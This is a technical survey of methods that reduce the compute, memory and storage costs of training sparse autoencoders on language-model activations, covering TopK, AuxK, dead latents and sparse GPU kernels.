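# Methods that cut the cost of training sparse autoencoders

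## What a sparse autoencoder computes and what its training costs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can interpret. An activation is the vector that a layer of the language model produces for each token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE rewrites this vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.

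SAEs became popular in 2023, and training them has taken a lot of compute and storage from early on. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained SAEs on every layer of two Gemma 2 language models and on a few layers of a third. They used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) still described a full suite as highly resource-intensive. They covered every layer of Alibaba's two smaller Qwen3 models, but only layers 0 to 8 of the 8-billion-parameter one.

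### What the dictionary is for

Many neurons in a neural network respond to several unrelated things, which makes individual neurons poor units for studying the network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. This can work as long as only a few features are present at a time.

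If the hypothesis holds, the task is to recover the directions from the activations alone, a problem known as dictionary learning. Sparsity makes this tractable even though the activation vector has fewer entries than there are features. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms but settled on the SAE, partly because it scales to very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot use.

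A good dictionary lets researchers see which concepts are active on a given token and then intervene on them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Using selected features, He and colleagues pushed Qwen3 models towards refusing requests.

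The cost problem starts with the number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of only 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues went up to 34 million, and estimated, according to Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, that orders of magnitude more remained to be found. Bigger language models make this worse. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, held the number of active latents fixed and found that larger models need wider SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. (A latent is one hidden unit of the SAE; the width, M, is the total number of latents.)

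A wider SAE isn't necessarily better, though. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a dictionary vector for each possible one, but nobody would learn anything from it.

### The ReLU autoencoder

The basic design has two layers. Write x for the activation vector and d for its length. The encoder computes how strongly each of the M latents fires:

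z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

W_enc is a matrix with M rows and d columns, b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The values before the ReLU are the pre-activations. The decoder then adds up the dictionary vectors of the latents that fired, each weighted by its strength:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Almost all of the SAE's parameters sit in the two matrices, which have 2Md entries between them.

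Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher picks. The penalty pushes most latents to exactly zero on any token. M is usually much larger than d, so an SAE with no penalty could reproduce its input without separating anything, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which appeared around the same time as the Anthropic work, uses the same kind of penalty.

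Researchers want few latents to be active, but the number of active latents changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. They use the L1 penalty as a substitute. The penalty shrinks the strengths of the latents that should fire as well as those that should not. The SAE can also lower the penalty without changing its output by making z smaller and the dictionary vectors longer. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix the dictionary vectors at unit length, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its vector. Because λ does not set the number of active latents directly, researchers have to try several values to reach a target.

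### Measuring the result

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. It was below 300 in all three of Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, the largest of which had 34 million latents.

Reconstruction error is the first term of the loss, averaged over tokens. Its raw value depends on the scale of the activations, so most papers divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation. Explained variance is one minus this normalised error. It means little without the L0, because activations are easier to reconstruct with more active latents. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) compares SAE designs at equal width. One design reached an explained variance of 0.763 with about 100 latents per token, while two others reached about 0.68 with 32. The paper rightly does not rank them, since their L0 values differ.

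Loss recovered looks at the language model's behaviour instead. The researcher replaces the activation with the SAE's reconstruction in the middle of a forward pass and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

Each L is the model's prediction loss, measured with the activation set to zero, with the reconstruction in place, and with nothing changed. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. But zeroing a layer's activation can raise the loss so much that even a poor SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4, yet with its reconstructions in place the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Some papers therefore report just the increase in loss, L_SAE − L_original, called delta loss.

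An SAE can score higher on one of these measures than on another. On one set of activations from GPT-2 small, an SAE trained by Mudide and colleagues explained 99.9% of the variance but recovered 88.8% of the loss. Researchers disagree about which measure to hold fixed when comparing costs, and none directly measures whether a person can interpret the features.

### Six matrix computations

Mudide and colleagues break a training step into six main computations. Two run the SAE forwards, and four calculate how to change its parameters.

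| Computation | What it multiplies | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | W_enc and the input | M pre-activations |
| Decoder forward pass | W_dec and the latent strengths z | The reconstruction |
| Decoder gradient | The reconstruction error and z | A correction to every entry of W_dec |
| Latent gradient | W_dec, transposed, and the error | The effect of each latent on the error |
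| Encoder gradient | The latent gradient and the input | A correction to every entry of W_enc |
| Pre-bias gradient | W_enc, transposed, and the latent gradient | A correction to b_pre |

Each of these computations does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of the Md entries in a matrix. It therefore takes about 2Md floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token, and the whole step takes about 12Md. A standard rule of thumb for neural networks, that training takes six FLOPs per parameter per token, gives the same figure because the SAE has 2Md parameters.

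In their main experiments, Mudide and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model with about 124 million parameters and d = 768. Their reference SAE had a width of 24,576, so one matrix multiplication takes about 37.7 million FLOPs per token and the full training step takes about 226 million. Training on 820 million tokens therefore takes roughly 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

The count assumes dense arithmetic, which includes multiplications by zero. Nearly all of z is zero, and Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels (low-level GPU routines) that exploit this in every computation except the encoder forward pass, which must compute all M pre-activations to determine which latents fire.

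Training compute also grows faster than width. The arithmetic per token is proportional to the width M, and wider SAEs need more tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 rose roughly as M to the power 0.65. Doubling the width therefore roughly triples the compute needed to train an SAE to convergence.

Training time depends on how much of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity a run uses, as well as on its FLOPs. After careful optimisation, Lieberum and colleagues used about half of the peak capacity of eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, and processed one batch for an SAE of width 131,072 in 45 milliseconds. At this speed, with their batches of 4,096 tokens, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

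### Producing the activations

Before an SAE can train, the language model has to run over the text. The model's weights stay frozen, so it needs only a forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOPs per token for each parameter used. For GPT-2 small that is about 250 million FLOPs per token, slightly more than the SAE's training step. The pass can stop at the layer under study. Mudide and colleagues took their activations about three-quarters of the way through the model, and stopping there reduces this to around 130 million, still more than half of what the SAE uses.

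The balance can shift much further with larger language models. *PULSE* (2026), a paper on choosing prompt examples, puts a full forward pass at 5.2 billion FLOPs per token for Gemma 2 2B and 16 billion for Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares these figures with the 12Md count at widths that Lieberum and colleagues and Koriagin and colleagues trained.

| Language model | d | SAE width | SAE step, billion FLOPs per token | Full forward pass, billion FLOPs per token |
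|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 24,576 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.45 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 1,048,576 | 29 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32,768 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 6.4 | 16 |

Training an SAE takes as much compute as running the language model when 12Md = 2P, or M = P/(6d), where P is the number of parameters the forward pass uses. For full passes, this break-even width is roughly 27,000 latents on GPT-2 small, 190,000 on Gemma 2 2B and 330,000 on Llama 3.1 8B. Below it, running the language model takes more compute than training a single SAE. Sparse kernels raise the break-even width because they reduce only the SAE's compute.

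This holds for one SAE trained on activations as the model produces them. If several SAEs train on the same activations, they share the forward passes, and training the SAEs can take far more compute than producing the activations. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026), which applies SAEs to an image generator, reports about 11 GPU-hours for generating images and extracting activations, and about 672 GPU-hours for training all its SAE configurations. Producing the activations took under 2% of the total GPU-hours.

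### The other costs

Sharing activations between runs usually means storing them. One activation from Llama 3.1 8B takes 8 KiB at 16-bit precision, and Koriagin and colleagues calculate that 1.28 billion of them fill 9.54 TiB. Lieberum and colleagues stored theirs at 32-bit precision and needed about 100 TiB for 8 billion tokens from a single site in Gemma 2 9B. Even so, they estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. The disks also have to be fast, because a single training run on Gemma 2 9B needs more than 1 GiB of data per second. The team built a system of shared data servers to keep up.

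Chip memory also limits training. Each token in a batch has M pre-activations, and training must compute them all before it can discard most of them. In the GPT-2 small example, a batch of 8,192 tokens has about 200 million pre-activations, over five times the number of parameters in the SAE. Gao and colleagues mostly used batches of 131,072 tokens. With batches that large, an SAE with 16 million latents has about 2 trillion pre-activations per step, which take up about 4 terabytes at 16-bit precision if they are all stored at once.

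No single chip holds that much, so a very wide SAE has to be split across chips, which then spend time communicating. Gao and colleagues split their largest one 512 ways. An SAE has only two layers, so the chips have little other work to do while data is in transit, and they report that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than their optimised one at the largest scales. Lieberum and colleagues found that dividing the SAE itself requires less communication than giving each chip a full copy and a share of the data, because chips with full copies have to exchange the full gradients. They still preferred full copies for their narrowest SAEs, where the bottleneck was loading data onto the chips.

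Dead latents, which have stopped firing, waste compute because a dense training step uses as much compute on each one as on a live latent. Most papers call a latent dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in Templeton and colleagues' SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million, which left the largest SAE with about 12 million live latents.

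Tuning learning rates and λ takes additional training runs whose autoencoders nobody uses afterwards. Published compute figures often cover only the final configurations, as the 672 GPU-hours above do.

The compute needed to evaluate a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends on what is being measured. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on one A100 GPU to train an SAE on a language model and 10 minutes to evaluate it. Checking whether features have accurate explanations can take much more compute, since it may require a second language model to predict, from a written explanation, where each feature will fire. Gao and colleagues called one part of this check "extremely expensive" with GPT-4 as the second model and used a cruder method instead.

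Training has so many separate costs that it is easy to report a saving on one and overlook the others. *SPARC* (2025), which trains one shared SAE on several models, compares its training cost with that of a rival method but leaves out the pass that produces the activations, on the grounds that this pass costs about the same for both. The comparison is fair for deciding which method costs less, but it doesn't show how much of the total cost either one would save.

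The compute saved by a more efficient training step depends heavily on how many SAEs share the same activations. Suppose a new architecture cuts the compute for an SAE's training step by a factor of ten, and someone uses it to train a single SAE of width 32,768 halfway through Llama 3.1 8B. The step falls from 1.6 billion FLOPs per token to 0.16 billion. Producing the activations still takes about 8 billion, so total compute falls by about 15%. If 20 SAEs share the same activations, it falls by about 72%.

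A method therefore saves compute if it reaches the same quality with fewer total resources. If it uses less arithmetic but more storage, communication, tuning or tokens, it trades one resource for another, and whether that is worthwhile depends on which resource the researcher is short of.

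## TopK: fixing the number of active features

With a ReLU autoencoder, a researcher picks λ, trains the SAE and then finds out how many latents fire. With TopK, the researcher picks that number, k, in advance. For each token the encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

The decoder stays the same, and the loss is the squared error alone:

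loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

L0 equals k by construction. In their code, Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in case one of the k values is negative, which almost never happens for reasonable choices of k. They leave out the encoder offset b_enc, which made no difference to the final error.

The idea is much older than its use on language models. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted a cheap replacement for sparse coding, in which an algorithm searches for the best few dictionary vectors for every single input. They trained on small images, such as handwritten digits, and used one matrix for both encoder and decoder. Keeping the k largest pre-activations amounts to the first step of such a search. They proved that this step finds the right vectors if

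kμ ≤ z_k / (2z_1)

Here μ is the largest overlap (absolute inner product) between any two dictionary vectors, and z_1 and z_k are the largest and smallest of the k true strengths. Modern SAEs can't meet the condition for this guarantee, so the case for TopK on language models rests on experiments. With k = 32, the condition requires every overlap to be below 1/64, or about 0.016, but any 32,768 unit vectors in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.035.

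Gao and colleagues ran most of those experiments in 2024. Their largest SAE has 16 million latents, and they trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.

### Shrinkage and the search for λ

The L1 penalty makes active latents too weak. Suppose an activation contains one dictionary vector, of unit length, with strength a. The ReLU autoencoder then minimises (a − z)² + λz, and the minimum is at z = a − λ/2. Even if the SAE has found exactly the right direction, the latent's value is λ/2 too low, and the SAE misses the feature entirely when a is below λ/2. TopK has no such penalty, so it doesn't shrink the values it keeps. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that ReLU corresponds to penalising the L1 norm, and TopK to penalising the number of active latents.

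Gao and colleagues measured the shrinkage. They froze a trained decoder and the set of latents that fired on each token, then searched for the strengths that minimised the error. In ReLU autoencoders, the best strengths tended to be higher than the encoder's. In TopK autoencoders, the corrections were smaller and went in both directions. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the error gap between ReLU and TopK, so TopK must also be learning a better dictionary or choosing better latents from it.

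Removing λ also makes SAEs easier to compare. A ReLU autoencoder rarely reaches a chosen L0 exactly, and Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between runs to estimate its error at L0 = 128. JumpReLU, a later design, has the same difficulty because it also uses a penalty. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), reaching a particular L0 with JumpReLU takes extensive tuning, and the original JumpReLU evaluations compared SAEs with quite different L0 values. This advantage of TopK has probably shrunk since then, because He and colleagues trained their JumpReLU autoencoders towards a target L0 with the penalty coefficient fixed at 1.

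### Comparisons with ReLU, Gated and ProLU

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU and with two designs meant to prevent shrinkage. A Gated SAE uses separate computations to determine which latents fire and how strongly. ProLU sets every pre-activation below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Both still require tuning an L1 coefficient.

The main tests used layer 8 of GPT-2 small. At a width of 32,768, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU for the same L0, and about the same error as Gated. At a width of 131,072, TopK had the lowest delta loss. With L0 held at 128, the error fell faster with width for TopK than for ReLU, so the gap grew as the SAEs got larger. Results on GPT-4 were similar, though the researchers had less confidence in those runs.

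The baselines had about as few dead latents as the TopK autoencoders, or fewer, so dead latents don't explain these results. TopK latents were also easier to describe. Explanations built from simple token patterns caught over 1.5 times as many activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with slightly more false positives.

TopK's advantage over ReLU has held up well. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs with seven designs, mostly to test measures other than reconstruction. On Gemma 2 2B at L0 below 100, TopK came second in loss recovered, behind its variant BatchTopK, and ReLU came last. At L0 between 100 and 500, most designs were about equal, but ReLU still trailed.

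The parity with Gated is less certain, since Gated did worse than TopK at low L0. It's hard to say which result is right. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that published comparisons of the two differ in how they match widths, measure fidelity and handle dead latents.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports results for ReLU and TopK at three widths, again on Gemma 2 2B. The table shows the results at about 80 active latents per token, with error measured as raw squared error.

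| Width | Error, ReLU | Error, TopK | Delta loss, ReLU | Delta loss, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.04 | 1.91 | 0.526 | 0.222 |
| 16,384 | 2.51 | 1.59 | 0.341 | 0.154 |
| 65,536 | 2.18 | 1.41 | 0.246 | 0.114 |

TopK's error is 35% to 37% lower at every width, and its delta loss is 54% to 58% lower. Gao and colleagues also found that TopK helped more with prediction than with reconstruction. The gap in error grew with width in their runs but doesn't here. Dead latents may be part of the reason. Every TopK latent fired on the evaluation text at width 4,096, but only about 80% did at 65,536.

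### Dead latents, tied initialisation and AuxK

Dead latents can waste most of the compute in a training run. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, only about 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, so training used almost three times as much compute per live latent as the width would suggest. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, which makes the compute per live latent up to ten times as high.

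A latent that doesn't fire has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and training can't improve it. Makhzani and Frey had already seen this with k = 15 on handwritten digits. Training assigned groups of images to a few hidden units early on, and the other units never changed. They avoided this by starting at k = 100 and lowering k steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

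Gao and colleagues used two other remedies. The first, tied initialisation, draws a random direction for each dictionary vector and gives the encoder the same direction, so that each latent starts out detecting the vector it adds to the output. When a latent fires, the vector it adds then points at least partly towards the input, which is a better start than adding a random vector. Training can later move the two directions apart. Tied initialisation reduced the number of dead latents and substantially reduced the error.

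The second remedy is an additional loss called AuxK, which trains dead latents on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct:

1. Count how long each latent has been silent, and flag it as dead after 10 million tokens. With batches of 131,072 tokens, that is about 76 steps.
2. Run the SAE as usual and compute the error it leaves, e = x − x̂.
3. Take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and decode them with the ordinary decoder. Call the result ê.
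4. Add α‖e − ê‖² to the loss, with α typically 1/32.

The dead latents receive gradients that push them towards the part of the activation missing from the reconstruction. Once a dead latent ranks among the k largest on some token, it fires normally and no longer counts as dead. The encoder has already computed all the pre-activations, so AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute.

With both remedies, 7% of latents were dead in the 16-million-latent SAE. If the remedies cut the share of dead latents from 90% to 7%, an SAE would have 9.3 times as many live latents for 1.1 times the compute, so the compute per live latent would fall by a factor of about 8.5. This is only a rough estimate, because the two percentages come from different SAEs on different language models, and it doesn't account for whether the live latents are useful.

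Later work mostly confirms that AuxK reduces the number of dead latents. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that 61% to 83% of latents were dead at three layers of Qwen3-8B without the auxiliary loss, and almost none with it. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), which applies SAEs to text embeddings, AuxK cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216 at k = 64, but only from 1,296 to 184 at k = 128. The settings have barely changed since 2024. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses the same 10-million-token window and the same loss coefficient of 1/32, and found at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint.

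It works less well when k is very small. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses synthetic data, still found dead latents at L0 = 15 in two variants of TopK. Many of these latents fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive.

Very large values of k can leave most of a dictionary unused. In the *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* results at k = 640, 23.3% of latents (about 950) fired on the evaluation text at width 4,096, 6.8% (about 1,100) at 16,384, and 2.6% (about 1,700) at 65,536. Making the dictionary 16 times wider less than doubled the number of latents in use, and the error stayed the same.

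### When AuxK is not enough

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) investigates why the same TopK recipe leaves 72% of latents dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures, but almost none on GPT-2. It finds that many latents are dead before training begins.

Write μ for the mean activation and w for a latent's encoder direction. With the offsets at zero, the latent's pre-activation splits into two parts:

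w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every token. If the mean is large compared with the variation around it, the first part decides everything. A latent that points away from the mean has a negative pre-activation on every input, and one that points strongly towards it fires on all of them. Simon and colleagues measure this with γ, the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive the chance that a latent's pre-activation is never positive on 100,000 inputs:

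P = Φ(−4.26/γ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At γ = 1 the chance is about 1 in 100,000, and at γ = 8 it is about 30%. TopK makes matters worse, because a latent can have a positive pre-activation and still never be among the k largest. For large γ, the chance that a latent never makes the selection is roughly

P = Φ(t − 4.26/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/M)

With k = 64 and M = 8,192, t is about 2.42, so at γ = 8 about 97% of latents start out dead. Real activations aren't exactly normal, but the rank correlation between γ and the share of latents dead in this way was 0.89 across 454 model-layer combinations.

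Training can repair the damage if b_pre learns the mean, but this is slow when the mean is large. AuxK doesn't speed it up, because it ignores negative pre-activations and so can't revive a latent that has no positive ones. Setting b_pre to the centre of the activations before training starts fixes the problem and adds no computation per step. On one layer of ESM3, another protein model, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, but almost none with centring. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents also captured 100 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one with 8,192, and used roughly a quarter of the arithmetic per token.

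Gao and colleagues' recipe already includes this fix, since it initializes b_pre to the geometric median of the activations. The fix also matters less for language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried.

### What TopK adds to a training step

Picking the k largest of M pre-activations takes little arithmetic, so it adds little to a FLOP count, but it takes time because the chip has to go through all of them in memory. *Prof-K* (Dziarmaga, Struski et al., 2026) timed this selection in BatchTopK, which picks the largest values across a whole batch instead of token by token. On Nvidia H100 hardware, with widths from 65,536 to 262,144, PyTorch's standard routine took 18.5% to 25% of each training step.

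A faster replacement for the standard selection routine estimates a cutoff from a small random sample, discards everything below it in one pass, and runs an exact selection on the rest. It selects the same latents as the standard routine and makes training 1.20 to 1.30 times faster. At width 262,144, with batches of 4,096 tokens, it cut a billion-token run from 9.7 GPU-hours to 7.8. Plain TopK makes many small selections instead of one huge one, so selection could take a quite different share of the time for each training step.

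TopK also requires extra communication when the dictionary is split across chips. Each chip can decide which of its own ReLU latents fire, because that depends only on each latent's pre-activation, but TopK has to compare pre-activations across all the chips. In Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, 512 shards of about 32,000 latents each had to exchange their leading candidates in every forward pass to find the k largest overall. To limit the traffic, the researchers capped the number of candidates each shard could send.

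TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term. Gao et al. thought this was probably suboptimal and would have preferred to fix only the average number. He et al. chose JumpReLU, which lets the number vary from token to token, citing earlier work that had found it slightly better than TopK.

### Cheaper runs, fewer runs or lower error

TopK alone doesn't reduce the compute needed for a training step. The encoder still computes all M pre-activations, and the selection and AuxK add more computation. But a small, fixed k suits kernels that skip the zeros in z, and those kernels can greatly reduce the compute per step.

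TopK reduces the number of training runs because a researcher who wants an SAE at L0 = 64 can set k = 64 instead of trying several values of λ. The learning rate still needs tuning. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) searched over a grid of learning rates for their TopK autoencoders, which was practical because each SAE took only about an hour on two A100 GPUs. At the scale of GPT-4, Gao and colleagues had to tune on small SAEs and extrapolate.

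TopK also requires choosing k, which sets the L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. Karvonen and colleagues found no value of k that was best for every task and suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

Changing k after training works poorly. Gao and colleagues found that using slightly more latents than in training still reduces the error, but using many more increases it. Adding a second loss term at 4k fixed this but slightly increased the error at k. ReLU autoencoders are more flexible. Training one with a weak penalty and then keeping only its largest latents sometimes works better than training another with a stronger penalty.

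TopK's clearest benefit is lower error at the same width and L0, and the reduction can be large enough for a smaller autoencoder to replace a larger one, which saves compute. In the Gemma 2 2B results above, the TopK autoencoder with 4,096 latents has lower error than the ReLU one with 65,536 (1.91 against 2.18), and lower delta loss too. By the 12Md count, training it takes about 0.11 billion FLOPs per token instead of 1.8 billion. Running Gemma up to the middle layer adds about 2.6 billion in both cases, so the total for a single SAE falls by a little under 40%.

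Whether that is a real saving depends on what the SAE is for, because the smaller dictionary has a sixteenth as many features and most people who train a wide SAE want many features. Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better features, either. Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU autoencoders of width 65,536 with more than 200 active latents were the best of all those they tested at detecting a known concept with a single latent. At a given width, TopK takes slightly more compute per step than ReLU, but it avoids the search for λ and usually gives a more accurate reconstruction.

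## Sparse decoder kernels

A TopK autoencoder with k = 32 and a width of 24,576 uses 0.13% of its latents on each token. Dense code still multiplies the whole decoder matrix by the latent vector z, including the zeros. Sparse kernels skip the zeros and produce the same results apart from rounding, so switching to them doesn't reduce reconstruction quality.

### What multiplying by zero costs

A GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads run in parallel to carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. It reads its inputs from the GPU's memory, does the arithmetic and writes the result back.

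In the GPT-2 small example (d = 768, M = 24,576), a dense decoder forward pass takes 37.7 million FLOPs per token, but only 32 dictionary vectors contribute. Multiplying each by its latent's strength and adding them up takes 2 × 32 × 768 = 49,152 FLOPs, or 1/768 as many. Memory use falls by a similar amount, since the dense z has 24,576 entries per token, while a list of the active latents needs 32 strengths and 32 indices.

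### OpenAI's two kernels

Gao and colleagues wrote two kernels for sparse decoders. DenseSparseMatmul multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one. MatmulAtSparseIndices computes only selected entries of the product of two dense matrices.

The decoder forward pass uses DenseSparseMatmul to look up the active dictionary vectors and add them. The same kernel computes two of the gradients. The gradient for a dictionary vector is the reconstruction error multiplied by its latent's activation, so a latent that didn't fire on a token contributes nothing to the decoder gradient. It contributes nothing to the encoder gradient either, because TopK blocks the gradient for latents it sets to zero.

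MatmulAtSparseIndices computes the latent gradient, which measures how each latent affects the error. Each latent's gradient requires the inner product of its dictionary vector with the error vector. Both vectors are dense, but only the 32 latents that fired need gradients, so the kernel computes 32 inner products instead of 24,576.

The pre-bias gradient needs no special kernel. The offset b_pre enters the encoder through W_enc (x − b_pre), so its correction includes W_enc, transposed, times g, where g is the gradient at the pre-activations. Dense code does this multiplication for every token t and then adds up the results. Since matrix multiplication is linear, the order doesn't matter:

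Σ_t (W_encᵀ g_t) = W_encᵀ (Σ_t g_t)

Gao and colleagues sum the gradients over the batch before multiplying once. With 8,192 tokens in a batch, this multiplication takes about 4,600 FLOPs per token. The decoder also uses b_pre but only adds it to the output, so that part of b_pre's gradient needs no matrix multiplication.

| Computation | How OpenAI's code does it | Dense, million FLOPs per token | Sparse, million FLOPs per token |
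|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | Dense multiplication | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| Decoder forward pass | DenseSparseMatmul | 37.7 | 0.05 |
| Decoder gradient | DenseSparseMatmul | 37.7 | 0.05 |
| Latent gradient | MatmulAtSparseIndices | 37.7 | 0.05 |
| Encoder gradient | DenseSparseMatmul | 37.7 | 0.05 |
| Pre-bias gradient | Sum over the batch, then multiply | 37.7 | 0.005 |
| Total | | 226 | 38 |

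### The sixfold limit

Only the encoder forward pass still needs a dense multiplication for every token. For a batch of B tokens, the saving is therefore

12Md / (2Md + 8kd + 2Md/B) = 6 / (1 + 4k/M + 1/B)

This factor approaches 6 as k shrinks relative to M and the batch grows. In the example it is 5.97. It depends little on k, and with k = 512 the arithmetic would still fall by a factor of 5.5.

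The same count explains why AuxK takes little compute with sparse kernels. Training 512 dead latents through them takes about 3.1 million FLOPs per token here, or 8% of the step's compute, close to the 10% that Gao and colleagues report. With dense kernels, AuxK would need roughly three more full multiplications and increase the compute per step by about half.

The sixfold limit applies only to the SAE's training step. Running GPT-2 small up to the layer under study still takes about 130 million FLOPs per token, so for a single SAE the total falls from about 356 million to 168 million, a factor of 2.1. If 20 SAEs share the activations, the total falls by a factor of about 5.2.

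### How a naive implementation can be ten times slower

Gao and colleagues say that a naive implementation can be ten times slower at the largest scales. This is consistent with the sixfold limit, which counts only arithmetic. They don't break down the tenfold gap, but their description of the system suggests what causes the rest of the slowdown.

Much of the benefit of sparse kernels probably comes from using less memory. With 16 million latents and batches of 131,072 tokens, dense code has to handle z and its gradient as well as the pre-activations, each with about 2 trillion entries. At k = 32, a sparse z has about 4 million. Code that runs out of memory has to use smaller batches, and Gao and colleagues found large batches very important for reducing the overhead of splitting the work across GPUs.

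Data layout also affects speed. GPUs read contiguous memory fastest, but each dictionary vector is a column of W_dec, and the usual row-by-row storage scatters its entries. Gao and colleagues store the matrix transposed so that each dictionary vector is contiguous. They also fuse many smaller operations, running several in one kernel so that the GPU doesn't have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back.

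After these changes, they found that the encoder forward pass took up much of the remaining compute and the pre-activations took up much of the memory. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, also describe the encoder as the main use of compute in a TopK design once the decoder is sparse. When they widened their dictionaries to 128 times the length of the activation vector, they had to halve the batch size to fit on one GPU.

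There are two fairly simple ways to save memory on pre-activations. The first is to split each batch before it reaches the encoder and process it in pieces. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, an open-source training library that follows Gao and colleagues' recipe, can do this. The second is to use a fused encoder, which selects the largest pre-activations in the same kernel that computes them and never stores the full set. *Flash-SAE*, another open-source library, uses a fused encoder and has an advertised memory reduction of 97%. Neither method reduces the encoder's arithmetic. An SAE can do that only by computing fewer pre-activations, as Switch autoencoders and factorised encoders do.

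The parameters also take up memory that sparse kernels can't free. Goodfire, an interpretability company, measured a dense training step for an SAE with 262,144 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using one H100 GPU and 4,096 tokens per step. At full precision, the step took 0.179 seconds and used 49.6 GiB of memory. The weights, their gradients and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each weight take up about 18 GiB. Each array with one entry per latent and token takes another 4 GiB. Storing the weights at 16 bits and the optimiser's averages at 8 bits cut memory use to 22.5 GiB and made the step 1.41 times faster, without any sparse kernels.

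### Measured speeds

Reported speedups for sparse kernels vary widely, mainly because they have different baselines and some cover only part of the training step.

In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) achieved one of the smaller gains, about 5%, by fusing the squared-error calculation into OpenAI's published decoder kernel. For an SAE of width 65,536 on Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 128 and a batch of 64 tokens, the time per step fell from 10.48 to 9.92 milliseconds, while peak memory stayed at about 6.4 GB. A version that computes the loss at every sparsity level up to 128 took 10.05 milliseconds.

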